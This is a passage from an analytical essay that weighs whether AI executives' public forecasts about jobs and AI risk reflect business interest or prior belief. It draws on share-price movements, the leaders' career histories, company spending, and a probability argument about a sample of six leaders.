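The rise had other possible causes, though. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the shares had dropped by more than 10% on their second day of trading, during a wider sell-off of AI companies. They later fell to $73.85, so some buyers were probably looking for a bargain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) notes that the shares had already climbed on the Friday, before the essay appeared, and that the Nasdaq index gained 1.45% on the Monday.

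Investors were also excited by a report that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Five days later Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had found did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, so some of the buying may have been based on a mistake. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributed the rise to rumours of better revenue and didn't mention the essay. It appeared 17 minutes after the New York market opened, when more than half of the day's gain had already happened.

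Even if the essay had caused the whole rise in the share price, that wouldn't establish Amodei's motive. He had to decide before he could see how investors would react, and a chief executive who announces a delay to his next product normally expects the price to fall.

His tone on jobs softened somewhat before the listing, while his tone on losing control of AI grew much more alarmed. Altman's tone changed in the same way, and in October VandeHei still described OpenAI as heading for a share offering. Business interest can be made to fit even this pattern, because customers and voters dislike hearing about lost jobs, while talk of dangerously powerful AI makes the product seem impressive and supports the case for rules on rivals. But that explanation came after the fact. Someone who knew only that two AI companies were about to sell shares would more likely have predicted that their leaders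 would play down both dangers.

### Did the beliefs come first?

A leader's forecast may also influence which company he starts. People who expect AI to be enormously powerful and dangerous are more likely to start a company like Anthropic. That would explain why the head of Anthropic gives warnings, so the warnings would not be evidence that Anthropic's interests produced them.

Amodei's history fits this well. He writes that he was a biologist who moved into AI in 2014 because he hoped it would help cure diseases, and that he was working on its risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. According to VandeHei, Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the making of the atomic bomb. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic chose to sell to businesses partly because consumer technology rewards companies for keeping people hooked, and that a business model that conflicts with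 your values will make you either betray them or become irrelevant. This is his own flattering account, and selling to businesses has also turned out to be very profitable. He added that he left OpenAI because he didn't trust its leaders, and that disagreements about safety wouldn't have been enough to make him leave.

Hassabis also held his main beliefs before Google bought DeepMind. According to VandeHei, he doubted that making models bigger would be enough. That old doubt explains his later date for AGI better than Google's business interests do. Altman, by contrast, has long believed in almost limitless scaling.

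This defence doesn't work for Huang and Zuckerberg, who founded Nvidia and Meta long before modern AI, and not because of a belief about AI and jobs. Their companies came to depend on AI later, so in their case it is more plausible that the business shaped the belief, or at least made an optimistic one comfortable. Huang could still be right. He has spent three decades watching customers find new uses for cheaper computing, which is a good reason to expect them to find more.

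A financial interest can also sustain a belief that came before it. Huamani reported that Amodei's fortune reached $22.7 billion on the day of the listing. He and the other founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. The promise is voluntary, and keeping it would still leave him with about $4.5 billion if his whole fortune is in Anthropic shares. Someone with that much at stake, and twelve years of work behind him, would find it hard to conclude that AI will be an ordinary technology.

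### What their spending reveals

The leaders' financial decisions may be better evidence of their beliefs than their statements. TBPN Digest summarises a discussion that includes the argument that Huang would keep every chip Nvidia makes and run the AI himself if he truly believed AGI was coming. Instead, he sells the chips to companies that compete with one another.

Suppose Nvidia can sell a chip for $30,000. If the same chip could do office work worth $2 an hour more than it costs to run, it would earn about $70,000 over four years, and Nvidia should keep it. If competition between AI companies cut that margin to 50 cents, the chip would earn only about $17,500, and Nvidia should sell it. The AI could be equally capable in both cases. So Huang's sales suggest that he doesn't expect one company to capture most of the gains, but they are weak evidence of how powerful he thinks AI will become.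 Nvidia also has other reasons to sell, because it lacks a leading model of its own and its customers would quickly turn to other chip makers if it stopped supplying them.

The AI companies' spending is too large to be a marketing exercise, and shows that they take their own technical forecasts seriously. By September, Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, according to AiSeek. That is about 11 times its annualised revenue at the end of October, which 金融界 reported as $81 billion.

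But this kind of evidence can't distinguish between Amodei's and Huang's predictions about jobs, because a huge number of data centres would be needed whether AI replaces office workers or each worker directs a hundred AI agents. Each company's hiring plans would be better evidence, especially for junior posts, because a leader who expects AI to make beginners more valuable should be recruiting them.

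### Six people, many explanations

Six people are too few to show which explanation is right. Amodei, Suleyman and Hassabis can be counted as the more alarming forecasters, and Altman (as he sounded in 2025), Huang and Zuckerberg as the more reassuring ones. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, so if exactly three of the leaders share a trait unrelated to their forecasts, such as a particular education or kind of customer, there is a 1 in 20 chance that those three are the alarming ones.

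If a match in either direction can be explained, as it can with business interest, an unrelated trait has a 1 in 10 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. With seven unrelated traits, the chance that at least one does so is about 52%, so it would be easy to find one and write a convincing article about it.

The six are also not independent of one another. They share investors, suppliers and interviewers, and four have worked alongside another of the six at DeepMind or OpenAI. When several change their tone in the same month, that may count as one piece of evidence rather than several. Comparing a leader's statements over time avoids some of these problems, but the technology, the law and the news also change between statements.

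A better test would be to track the private forecasts of the thousands of researchers who have moved between AI companies. If their forecasts changed soon after they moved, business interest would appear to be a powerful influence. If their forecasts stayed the same and they moved to companies whose leaders agreed with them, their beliefs came before their business interest.
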